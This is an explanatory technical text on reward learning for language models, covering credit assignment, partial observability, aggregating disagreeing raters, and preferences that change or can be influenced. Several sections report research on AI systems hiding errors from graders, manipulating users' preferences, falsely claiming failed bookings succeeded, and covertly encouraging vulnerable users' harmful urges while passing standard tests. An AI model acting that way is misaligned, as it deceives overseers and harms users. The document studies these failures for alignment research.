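For language models, the restriction to Markov rewards seems to disappear. *From r to Q* (2024) models text generation token by token and treats all the text so far as the state, so the state contains the complete history. Suppose a designer will accept either British or American spelling, as long as the response sticks to one. This is the written equivalent of always moving in the same direction, and a reward based only on the latest word couldn't express it. With the whole text as the state, a designer can turn any score of the finished response into a Markov reward by giving that score for the last token and 0 for every other token.

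But a state that includes the full history never recurs. In a language model, each token makes the text longer, and two responses to the same prompt share states only until they first differ. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ texts of ten tokens, too many for a table of values. What a model learns from one response therefore helps with another only if the network generalises. For this reason, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* questions whether rewards based on arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning.

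### One action or thousands

Developers can treat a response as one action or as a sequence of token choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the one-action view has no states or transitions to model, which loses little because the result of appending a token is fully predictable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) associates the one-action view with GRPO and the token-by-token view with PPO, whose value model estimates the expected return after every token.

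The two views assign credit differently. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. For a response y to a prompt x, the policy-gradient update becomes

(G − b) ∇ log π(y|x) = Σₜ (G − b) ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Every token gets the same factor, G − b. The token-by-token view can replace it with the change in expected return at each token. Suppose a model starts a mathematics problem with a 50% chance of success, finds a useful lemma, makes a sign error and gets the answer wrong:

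| Part of the response | Chance of success afterwards | Credit by change in value | Credit as one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful lemma | 80% | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Sign error | 10% | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Wrong answer | 0% | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The changes add up to −0.5, which is the reward of 0 minus the initial expectation of 0.5. Treating the whole response as one action makes the lemma less likely along with the error. This does not bias the updates, because the lemma will also appear in successful responses, and over enough samples both methods give the same average update if the estimated chances are right. But the one-action updates vary more, so training needs more responses to average out the noise.

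Giving every action equal credit becomes more of a problem as responses get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, estimates that responses run to about 500 tokens for easy mathematics problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. Agents that use tools often produce 100,000 to 500,000 tokens over 10 to 100 turns. If an agent fails because of one wrong tool call in its third turn, dozens of sound later actions get the same penalty as the mistake. Zhang acknowledges that equal credit is crude but works for shorter responses.

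Assigning credit more accurately requires an estimate of how well an unfinished response is going. Ordinary reward models do not provide one because their training uses only the score at the final token. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested whether such models could pick the better of two responses from the first half of each, and most did little better than chance. He then trained them to predict the final score at every token. For a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at the halfway point rose from 51.1% to 84.7%, while accuracy on complete responses barely changed. When a list of Fibonacci numbers contained 10 instead of 8, the predicted score dropped sharply at the error and partly recovered as later numbers were correct.

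These estimates are still only a rough guide to which step went wrong. On a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, Nikulkov's model scored 44.9 out of 100, compared with 78.3 for a larger model trained on labels for individual steps. The estimates also depend on which model finishes the response, since a strong model may recover from an error that a weak one would not.

Giving every token equal credit causes further problems when a response has several rewards. A reward for correct formatting may depend on only a few tags, but GRPO and GDPO, a method from Liu and colleagues, apply that reward's advantage to every token. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) directs each reward's advantage towards the tokens that matter for it. Its method gives each response the same advantages as GDPO, but had better average results on all three tasks and all six models in the study, and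 the gain grew with the number of rewards. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) applies a related idea to a single learned reward, using the reward model's gradients to estimate which tokens would affect the score.

### What the text leaves out

The text contains everything the model has written, but the reward may depend on facts outside the text. The same explanation can help one reader and confuse another, and the reader's wishes may change during the conversation. "The shop is open" can be true on Monday and false on Sunday. A command can delete a file without printing anything. In such cases, a reward computed from the text can at best match the true reward averaged over the possibilities the text leaves open.

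When an agent uses a web page or tool, the response may be unpredictable, and the conversation reveals only part of the environment's state. Zhang therefore treats each of the agent's complete turns as an action in a partially observable MDP. He proves that in this setting the text can fail to show even whether an action helped or harmed.

Suppose an agent's log omits the screenshots it saw. The agent restarts a server whenever the screen looks frozen, which happens half the time, and every task succeeds. Restarting might rescue frozen servers and do no harm to healthy ones, which would mean it raises the success rate by 50 percentage points on average. Or frozen servers might recover by themselves and restarting might break healthy ones, which would mean it lowers the success rate by 50 points. The log would look the same in both cases, so more logs of the same kind would not show whether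 restarting helps. Testing the server with and without a restart, from the same restored state, would show this.

### Graders who see only part of what happened

A grader often sees less than the policy does. Someone who asks an agent to install software may read its final message without looking at the commands it ran. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses RLHF in this situation. It assumes that graders form a belief about what happened from the part of the episode they can see, then rate the episode by its expected return under that belief. With enough comparisons, RLHF learns this apparent return rather than the true one.

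Let J be a policy's true average return and J_obs its apparent one. E⁺ is the average amount by which the grader overestimates episodes, counting underestimates as zero, and E⁻ is the average underestimate. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

RLHF favours the policy with the highest apparent return, J_obs. Suppose this policy has a higher J_obs but a lower true return, J, than the truly best policy. Then its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger than the best policy's. The grader must overestimate it more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, underestimate it less, which they call *overjustification*, or both. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

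In one example, an agent installing software can hide error messages. Suppose installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 5, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −4 and not trying 0. When the log is empty, the grader thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the agent didn't try, so an empty log looks worth −1.

| Policy | True average | Apparent average |
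|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2 |
| Do not install | 0 | −1 |

RLHF would favour hiding the errors. If the grader put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%, an empty log would look worse than a visible error, and showing errors would be the best policy by both measures. But in another example, suspicion makes the agent's behaviour worse. A successful installation leaves no message, and a sceptical grader assumes that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to print long logs that the grader would rather not read, a behaviour called overjustification.

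The same formula applies to longer tasks. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) uses a similar model for graders who lack the time to check an agent's full record. In that model too, an inferior policy can look optimal only if the grader's error in its favour exceeds its loss in true return.

One remedy is to include the grader's limited view in the model of how people choose. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated graders whose beliefs they knew exactly. In four cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy, the corrected version chose the right one in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the grader could not tell a clean successful installation from one where the agent had hidden errors, so no number of comparisons could reveal how the grader valued the two separately. Real graders' beliefs are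 unknown and differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap judgements of partial records with some expensive judgements of complete ones, or finding reliable ways to question the system about what the grader could not see.

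## Learning one reward from people who disagree

Graders can disagree even when they all have full information. One person may want a short answer and another a thorough one, but a reward model trained on both people's choices gives each response a single score. The meaning of that score depends on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that people prefer one to the other.

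### What the formula assumes

Because the formula puts all responses to a prompt on one scale, it makes predictions that developers can check against their data, and real choices may not match them. For example, if people prefer A to B by odds of 2 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, the formula predicts that they prefer A to C by 4 to 1 (the product of the two odds), or 80% of the time.

The formula also treats raters as interchangeable. A might win 60% of its comparisons with B because every rater finds the choice close and picks A 60% of the time, or because 60% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. In both cases, A's fitted score is only 0.41 higher than B's.

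*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating the formula as a local approximation that is useful mainly because it gives a simple loss. It adds that the choice of response pairs limits what a reward model can learn. If every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn about refusals and formatting but nothing about subtle falsehoods.

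### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose three equal groups of raters compare responses A, B and C. One group ranks them ABC, another BCA and another CAB.

| Comparison | Groups that prefer the first response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | ABC and CAB | A wins 2 to 1 |
| B against C | ABC and BCA | B wins 2 to 1 |
| C against A | BCA and CAB | C wins 2 to 1 |

Every rater is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle. To reproduce these odds, A would have to outscore B, B outscore C, and C outscore A, each by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. That is impossible, because the three differences must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts that each response in a pair has a 50% chance of being preferred.

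When responses have equal scores, RLHF doesn't change their relative probabilities from those of the reference model. If the reference model gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the fine-tuned model will do the same. Yet a model that always gave C would win 62% of comparisons against it, counting each tie as half a win.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a preference relation if and only if the relation has no cycles. It also shows that checking groups of three is enough to tell whether a cycle exists. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a smaller cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

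### Strong and weak preferences

Even without a cycle, a reward model can also give the higher score to the response with lower average welfare. Suppose 60% of raters prefer X to Y by 1 unit of welfare, and 40% prefer Y to X by 10 units. If all raters pick the response they prefer, X wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score. But choosing X over Y lowers average welfare by 3.4 units (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4).

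This result depends on how raters choose. If their choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula, raters who slightly preferred X would pick it only 73% of the time, while those who strongly preferred Y would almost always pick Y. X would then win just 44% of comparisons, and Y would get the higher score. But if 70% of raters preferred X, X would still win 51% of comparisons and get the higher score, even though Y would be better by 2.3 units on average.

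Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This benefits most users slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

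### Hidden context and the Borda count

In this example, the user's income is *hidden context*, which Siththaranjan and colleagues define as anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context can also be the rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied, a momentary mistake in judgement, or a fact only the rater could see.

If data is unlimited and every pair of responses is compared equally often, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss provably ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other responses.

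To see the effect, add a third response, Z. Suppose 60% of raters rank the responses XYZ and 40% rank them YZX.

| Response | Against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 60% |
| Y | 40% against X, 100% against Z | 70% |
| Z | 40% against X, 0% against Y | 20% |

A majority prefers response X to each alternative, but response Y gets the highest score. If the developers had compared only X and Y, X would have scored higher. The ranking of two responses therefore depends on which other responses the developers included in the comparisons.

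X can even be the best response on average. Suppose X, Y and Z are worth 10, 1 and 0 to the larger group, and 0, 2 and 1 to the smaller one. X averages 6 and Y averages 1.4. For every pair, the majority prefers the response with the higher average, yet Y gets the highest trained score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the larger group claimed to rank the responses XZY, Y's average would fall to 40% and Z's would rise to 50%, leaving X in first place.

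Hidden context is sometimes harmless. If it adds independent noise with the same distribution to the utility of every response, the reward model usually ranks responses by their average utility. But in general, no algorithm can recover average utility from comparisons alone. When raters pick what they prefer, a 60/40 split looks the same whether the minority cares ten times as much as the majority or a tenth as much. The Borda count tends to give less weight to extreme preferences than average utility does. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they do not claim that average utility is always the right target.

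### Many rewards fit the same comparisons

Comparisons don't fully determine the reward function, even when all raters share one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data.

Skalse and colleagues show that raters' mistakes can be informative. A rater who always picks the better response reveals only the order of the responses, so scores of 0, 1 and 2 for three responses produce the same choices as scores of 0, 1 and 10. If the rater's mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they also reveal the gaps between the scores. The best response then beats the middle one 73% of the time if its score is 2 and 99.99% of the time if its score is 10. This works only if the mistakes follow that exact formula, and Skalse and colleagues stress that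 other kinds of noise may not reveal the gaps.

In tasks with many steps, raters often compare whole trajectories. Their choices then cannot rule out the kind of bonus that Ng, Harada and Russell described, as long as the bonus does not depend on which state the trajectory starts in. The choices also cannot reveal the reward for a step the agent can never take.

A common reply is that a reward model only needs to rank outputs correctly. This is true for a developer who samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Skalse and colleagues make the related point that ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome.

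RLHF needs more than that, because its KL penalty weighs gains in reward against changes to the policy. In the earlier example with two responses, rewards of 0 and 1 with β = 0.25 raised the better response's probability to 86%. Rewards of 0 and 2 would raise it to 99.7%, even though the ranking is the same. GRPO cancels this doubling by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, but not a change that stretches some gaps between rewards more than others.

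Gaps between scores also matter when an action's result is uncertain. If three outcomes score 0, 1 and 10, an even chance of the worst or the best averages 5, which is better than a guaranteed middle outcome. If the best scores only 1.5, the gamble averages 0.75 and the middle outcome is better. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues find that noiseless comparisons, which reveal only the order of outcomes, can be insufficient for finding the best policy in an environment with random transitions.

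A reward function that works in one environment can also fail in another. If the reward depends on the next state, data from the first environment may barely constrain the reward wherever the transition probabilities differ. Finally, the reply assumes there is a correct ranking. When raters disagree, as they do about X and Y, someone has to decide what makes a ranking correct.

### Nash learning from human feedback

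Developers can avoid the problem of cycles by replacing scores with a *general preference model*, which takes two responses and directly estimates the probability that people prefer one to the other.

Such a model can represent each response by a vector instead of a single number. In the simplest version, the vector is an arrow on a plane. The score of one response against another is the product of the arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from one to the other. Swapping the responses reverses the score's sign, so the two responses' probabilities of winning add up to 1. Three arrows of length 1, spaced 120° apart, produce a cycle in which each response beats the next 70% of the time.

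*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested a vector-based model on four datasets containing cycles. One cycle ran from instruction following to honesty to helpfulness and back. The vector-based model got every comparison right, while a Bradley-Terry model got between 50% and 63% right. A single scale can satisfy at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle. The result confirms that vectors remove this limitation, but it doesn't show how often cycles occur in ordinary data.

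A preference model still has to be turned into a policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) does this by setting up a game in which two policies each write a response and the preference model picks the winner. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither policy can raise its win rate by changing alone. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this policy a *von Neumann winner*.

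In practice, developers add KL penalties. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the method to diffusion models, gives the objective as

J(π₁, π₂) = E[P(y₁ beats y₂)] − τ · KL(π₁, π_ref) + τ · KL(π₂, π_ref)

Policy π₁ is chosen to maximise J and π₂ to minimise it, so each is penalised for moving away from the reference model. The coefficient τ sets the strength of this penalty, as β does in RLHF.

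Without the penalties, the equilibrium for the ABC cycle is to give A, B and C a third of the time each. When 60% of raters rank the responses XYZ and 40% rank them YZX, the equilibrium is always to give X. Adding Z to the comparisons no longer changes the choice between X and Y. But Nash learning favours the majority however weak the majority's preference is, so it would still leave out the Pell Grant.

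The equilibrium can be hard to find. In the ABC cycle, a policy that leans towards A makes C the best reply, C makes B the best reply, and B makes A the best reply, so simple updates may keep cycling without converging. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* trains the policy against a mixture of itself and the initial model, and proves that this converges when the policy can be written as a table. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible source of instability in simple self-play and proposes a stabilised version.

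Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, proved fast convergence without a KL penalty, provided that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. The ABC cycle meets this condition. The condition fails whenever one response loses to all the others, so it is hard to meet for text, where many possible responses are nonsense.

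The published win rates provide little evidence about disagreement between people. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), a study of Direct Nash Optimization, cites the method's best-known result from 2024, in which a 7-billion-parameter model won 33% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, after a correction for length. GPT-4 Turbo had also labelled the training comparisons and written the reference answers.

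More recently, *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) evaluated two Nash methods on 100 prompts from each of three datasets, again with a language model as the judge. The judge compared each pair of responses in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed. This controls for a bias towards whichever response comes first, but one judge's verdicts do not show how well a policy serves people with different preferences.

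### Distributions, personal rewards and voting rules

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional* reward models, which give each response a probability distribution over possible scores. The more raters disagree about a response, the wider its distribution.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the answer pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The reward models had no information about which criterion applied. The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

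| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, pessimistic | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic version scores each response at the first percentile of its distribution. The improvement comes from this pessimism, since without it the distributional model did worse than the ordinary one. Pessimism is sensible when raters disagree about harm, but it also penalises responses that are divisive for other reasons. The 2023 experiment tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained on them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) continues this line of work and proves that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of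 a more general probabilistic one.

A *personalised* reward model takes information about the user as an input, which supplies some of the hidden context. It could learn to favour X for people who prefer X and Y for those who prefer Y, so neither group would lose out. Personalisation is less useful when one decision affects everyone, or when what a user wants would harm someone else.

When people must share one policy, developers can deliberately choose the rule for combining their preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses several options from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. Copyright holders could have a veto over the copying of their work. Judgements about harm could come mainly from the people most at risk, who are often better informed about it. When people seriously disagree, all the weight could go to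 the person with the strongest objection.

These rules can lead to different choices from the same rankings. The table applies four rules to the example in which 60% of raters rank the responses XYZ and 40% rank them YZX.

| Rule | Choice | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Bradley-Terry score | Y | Comparisons |
| Nash learning | X | Comparisons |
| Each group vetoes its last choice | Y | Rankings by group |
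| Highest average welfare | Depends on strength of preference | Strengths on a scale shared by all raters |

A developer who pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward model has in effect chosen a voting rule, the Borda count. Maximising average welfare requires information that comparisons do not provide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that comparing welfare between people needs a moral justification as well as data.

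### Are preferences the right target?

All these methods try to satisfy people's preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question that aim. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty, health or beauty, and that a preference only ranks one option above another. Suppose one rater picks an answer because it is honest about its uncertainty, and another picks it because it is short. Their labels are identical, but they may disagree about an answer that is honest and long. A developer needs to know people's reasons to predict how they would judge new cases.

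Wang and colleagues' results support this point. Both models they tested improved more with the bonus for matching human critiques than with a reward for correct verdicts alone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling choice in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where possible, and then decides. The weighing fails when the person cannot compare the options, as in the earlier choice between careers in music and law.

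Developers may also collect preferences that differ from what they care about. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, without having considered whether such a model should exist. If most annotators fail to notice a form of discrimination, a model trained on the majority judgement is likely to reproduce it.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and found that researchers rarely separate preferences from values. 79% of the papers did not define values, 82% used preferences in their place, and 91% did not specify whose values were meant.

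The sample probably overstates how dominant preferences are, because Smart and colleagues drew it from papers citing four well-known works, mostly on learning from human feedback. Some of their categories were hard to apply. Annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper based values on preferences or principles, but only 53% of the time on whether its account of values was "thick", meaning rooted in a particular social setting. Smart and colleagues recommend that alignment research draw on anthropology and study values in the settings where people hold them, but they don't offer a training method.

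Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose aligning each system with standards suited to its role. A good assistant, for example, would recognise that it may not know what a user wants, leave hard choices to the user, and refuse to harm others directly. The people a system affects would negotiate its standards, so different systems could have different ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on such standards more easily than on a single scale for ranking all consequences.

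When people can't agree, developers could use standards that those people would hypothetically accept, or let each group run its own system. Separate systems work well only if they have little effect on outsiders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement is more dangerous when the systems' effects are large, and hope that people would at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

A role-based standard still requires someone to judge, for instance, whether a particular answer respects a user's autonomy, and raters will disagree about that too. If developers train a reward model on those verdicts, the model will again combine them by a rule such as the Borda count.

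Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preferences as evidence about values but object to making them the target. They point out that RLHF already works much as they recommend when raters apply criteria such as truthfulness, and they accept a single reward for limited tasks such as buying groceries or solving mathematics homework, where people readily trade one value off against another. If preferences are treated as evidence, how much a comparison reveals depends on who made it, what question they were answering and what they knew. In the Pell Grant example, recording each student's income alongside their choices would show that the students who most need the information are a minority of those asked.

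## When preferences and surroundings change

Preferences can differ between people, and one person's preferences can also change. A student who ignores advice on financial aid this year may need it next year. The standard model of reinforcement learning does not allow for such changes because it assumes *stationarity*, meaning that its rules stay the same over time.

The word covers three assumptions, and each can fail without the others. Suppose a robot delivers lunches. If roadworks close a street, the same turn no longer leads to the same place, so the transition probabilities have changed. If a customer becomes a vegetarian, the same meal earns a different reward. And if a customer plans on Sunday to eat salads all week but orders chips at noon on Monday, the streets and the menu may not have changed. But lunch is now minutes away, and the customer weighs immediate pleasure against later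 health differently.

### Preferences that reverse as the moment approaches

The ordinary return uses *exponential* discounting, with the same factor γ for every day of delay. In *hyperbolic* discounting, value falls quickly over the first few days of delay and slowly after that. A simple version is

value = amount / (1 + days)

Under this formula, 50 points now are worth 50 and 100 points in three days are worth 25, so the 50 points are better. But when both rewards are ten days further away, the 100 points are better.

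| Discounting | Delay before the 50 points | Value of the 50 points | Value of 100 points three days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | None | 50 | 25 |
| Hyperbolic | Ten days | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.7 | None | 50 | 34.3 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.7 | Ten days | 1.41 | 0.97 |

As in the earlier choice between $100 and $110, no constant discount factor can produce this reversal, because a further delay multiplies both values by the same amount. Under the hyperbolic formula, the same delay reduces the two values by different proportions. The first day of waiting halves the value of a reward, while the eleventh reduces it by only a twelfth. Letting the discount vary from one transition to another, as Bowling and colleagues do, would not produce the reversal either, because the discounts for the days before the 50 points still scale both options equally.

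With the hyperbolic formula, the two options are equally good two days before the 50 points arrive. Before that moment, the agent plans to wait for the 100 points. Afterwards it prefers the 50, although it has learned nothing new. The Bellman equation assumes that the best plan from today contains the best plan from tomorrow, which is false for this agent. The agent might even give up some points to remove the option of taking the 50.

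People often behave in this way. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people plan to wait for the later option while both are distant, then switch to the immediate one as the choice approaches. Researchers have found this bias towards the present in how people handle money, schedule work and keep to medical treatment. A reward model fitted to the customer's orders at noon would therefore favour chips, while one fitted to orders placed on Sunday would favour salad. Each could predict its own data well, so the developer would have to decide which of the customer's preferences count.

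### When the system can change the reward function

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the MDP to cover conflicts of this kind. A *dynamic-reward MDP* (DR-MDP) is a tuple

M = (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

S and A are the sets of states and actions, as before. Each θ in Θ is a *cognitive state*, which includes everything about a person that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. The function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state together, so the system's actions can change what the person wants.

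In the main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them makes Bob a believer or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, he returns to his ordinary views.

| Who judges the step | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his ordinary views | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises *real-time reward*, which scores each step by Bob's judgement at that moment. Showing the first conspiracy theory scores −100 because Bob still has his ordinary views. Showing each later one scores 100 because by then he is a believer. Over H steps, always showing them totals 100(H − 2), while doing nothing totals 10H. Doing nothing is better over two steps, by 20 to 0, but showing them is better over three, by 100 to 30, and over ten, by 800 to 100. With no time limit, showing them is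 the better policy at any discount factor above 0.55, so only heavy discounting would remove the incentive.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for systems that can irreversibly change a person's reward function. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon favours the change. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

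A designer might instead maximise *initial reward*, which scores every step by the person's judgement at the start. This resembles fitting a reward model once and then training a policy on it. If Bob starts with his ordinary views, the best policy is never to show him conspiracy theories. But if he starts as a believer, the best policy is to show them forever, and to convert him again if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Refitting the reward model periodically may not help, because Bob would still be a believer and give the same answers.

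Maximising initial reward can also mean changing the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. By his initial judgement, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

A system that plans only two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, and a short horizon rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon. But it also leaves long-term harms out of the system's planning. Clickbait increases a user's engagement immediately and reduces their trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead chooses it, while one that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this problem was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

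### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, some of which refer to an *inaction policy*, under which the system always does nothing. They also use this policy as their baseline for influence, so a policy influences a person if it makes that person's reward function develop differently than it would under inaction.

| Objective | Whose judgement scores each step | What can go wrong |
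|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in early preferences, or makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have been under inaction | Gives up on improving preferences beyond their natural course, and still makes Derek a poet |
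| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the system may not influence it | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, with no planning ahead | Favours clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer selects as correct | The designer may select badly, and Derek's case can still arise |
| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

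Final reward gives the system the most freedom to influence people. Even with a single step, it favours showing Bob a conspiracy theory, because he then becomes a believer and scores that step at 100, while doing nothing scores 10. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to this objective, since annotators judge a response after reading it. If flattery or an air of authority sways them, the response scores higher.

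Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the acceptable policies, it selects one that cannot be improved under one reward function without getting worse under another. Inaction always scores highest under Bob's ordinary judgement, so the system can never show him conspiracy theories. This protects Bob, but the same rule would stop a teacher or therapist from doing anything that one of a student's or client's possible selves would object to.

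Defending real-time reward on the grounds that Bob is better off as a believer assumes that his ratings before and after his conversion are accurate, are on the same scale and can be added up. Carroll and colleagues also point out that Bob could exaggerate his ratings strategically, both before and after his conversion. If he knew how the system would use his ratings, he could lower his initial rating from −100 to −1,000 to prevent his conversion. As a believer, he could raise his later ratings in response, and the exaggeration would never end.

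These examples are small and invented, and in each one the designer is assumed to know every reward and probability. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to balance the risk of undesirable influence against the risk of doing too little. They are cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

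### Why adding preferences to the state is not enough

Adding a fact to the state solved the earlier problem of the person who wanted a banana after eating chocolate, and the same method works mathematically here. Carroll and colleagues prove that if the state records the full history, any rule for scoring histories can be written as an ordinary reward, as it can for a language model's text. But the designer has to choose the scoring rule first, which is the difficult part.

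Even if the state records whether Bob is a believer, the designer still has to decide what reward to give for showing a believer a conspiracy theory. A designer who chooses 100 accepts the believer's judgement and returns to real-time reward, while one who chooses −100 accepts Bob's ordinary judgement. This question didn't arise with the chocolate, because the person would agree both before and after eating it that a banana is the better second course.

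We cannot settle the question from the payoffs either. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling through her phone. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Her payoffs and transitions are the same as Bob's, so anyone who approves of the nudge but not of the conspiracy theories needs a reason beyond the payoffs and transitions.

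Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see changing preferences as another reason to align a general assistant with the standards of its role. Kanwal and Tran would instead regulate how systems change people's preferences. They note that schools and public-health campaigns already shape preferences deliberately. Under their proposal, people should endorse the changes on reflection and the changes should rest on sound knowledge, among other conditions. The knowledge condition could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, but the endorsement condition might not, since Bob may endorse his conversion as firmly as Diana endorses her exercise.

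### Training language models on users' approval

The same incentive can arise when developers train a language model on ratings from its users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models as simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly trained it on the simulated users' most positive and most negative ratings. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples without needing pairs of responses.

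The experiment had four settings. In one, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them. In another, the chatbot's booking tool failed, but users could not see this. In a third, users asked for advice about something harmful, such as trying smoking. The last involved political questions. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage the urges, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and agree with extreme political views.

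The advice setting is closest to Bob's case. Williams and colleagues assumed that users who went ahead would have a good experience at first and might then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else. This made the behaviour hard to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no change from the original model.

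Two remedies had limited success. Adding safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model flagged as harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the model learned to discourage users from booking.

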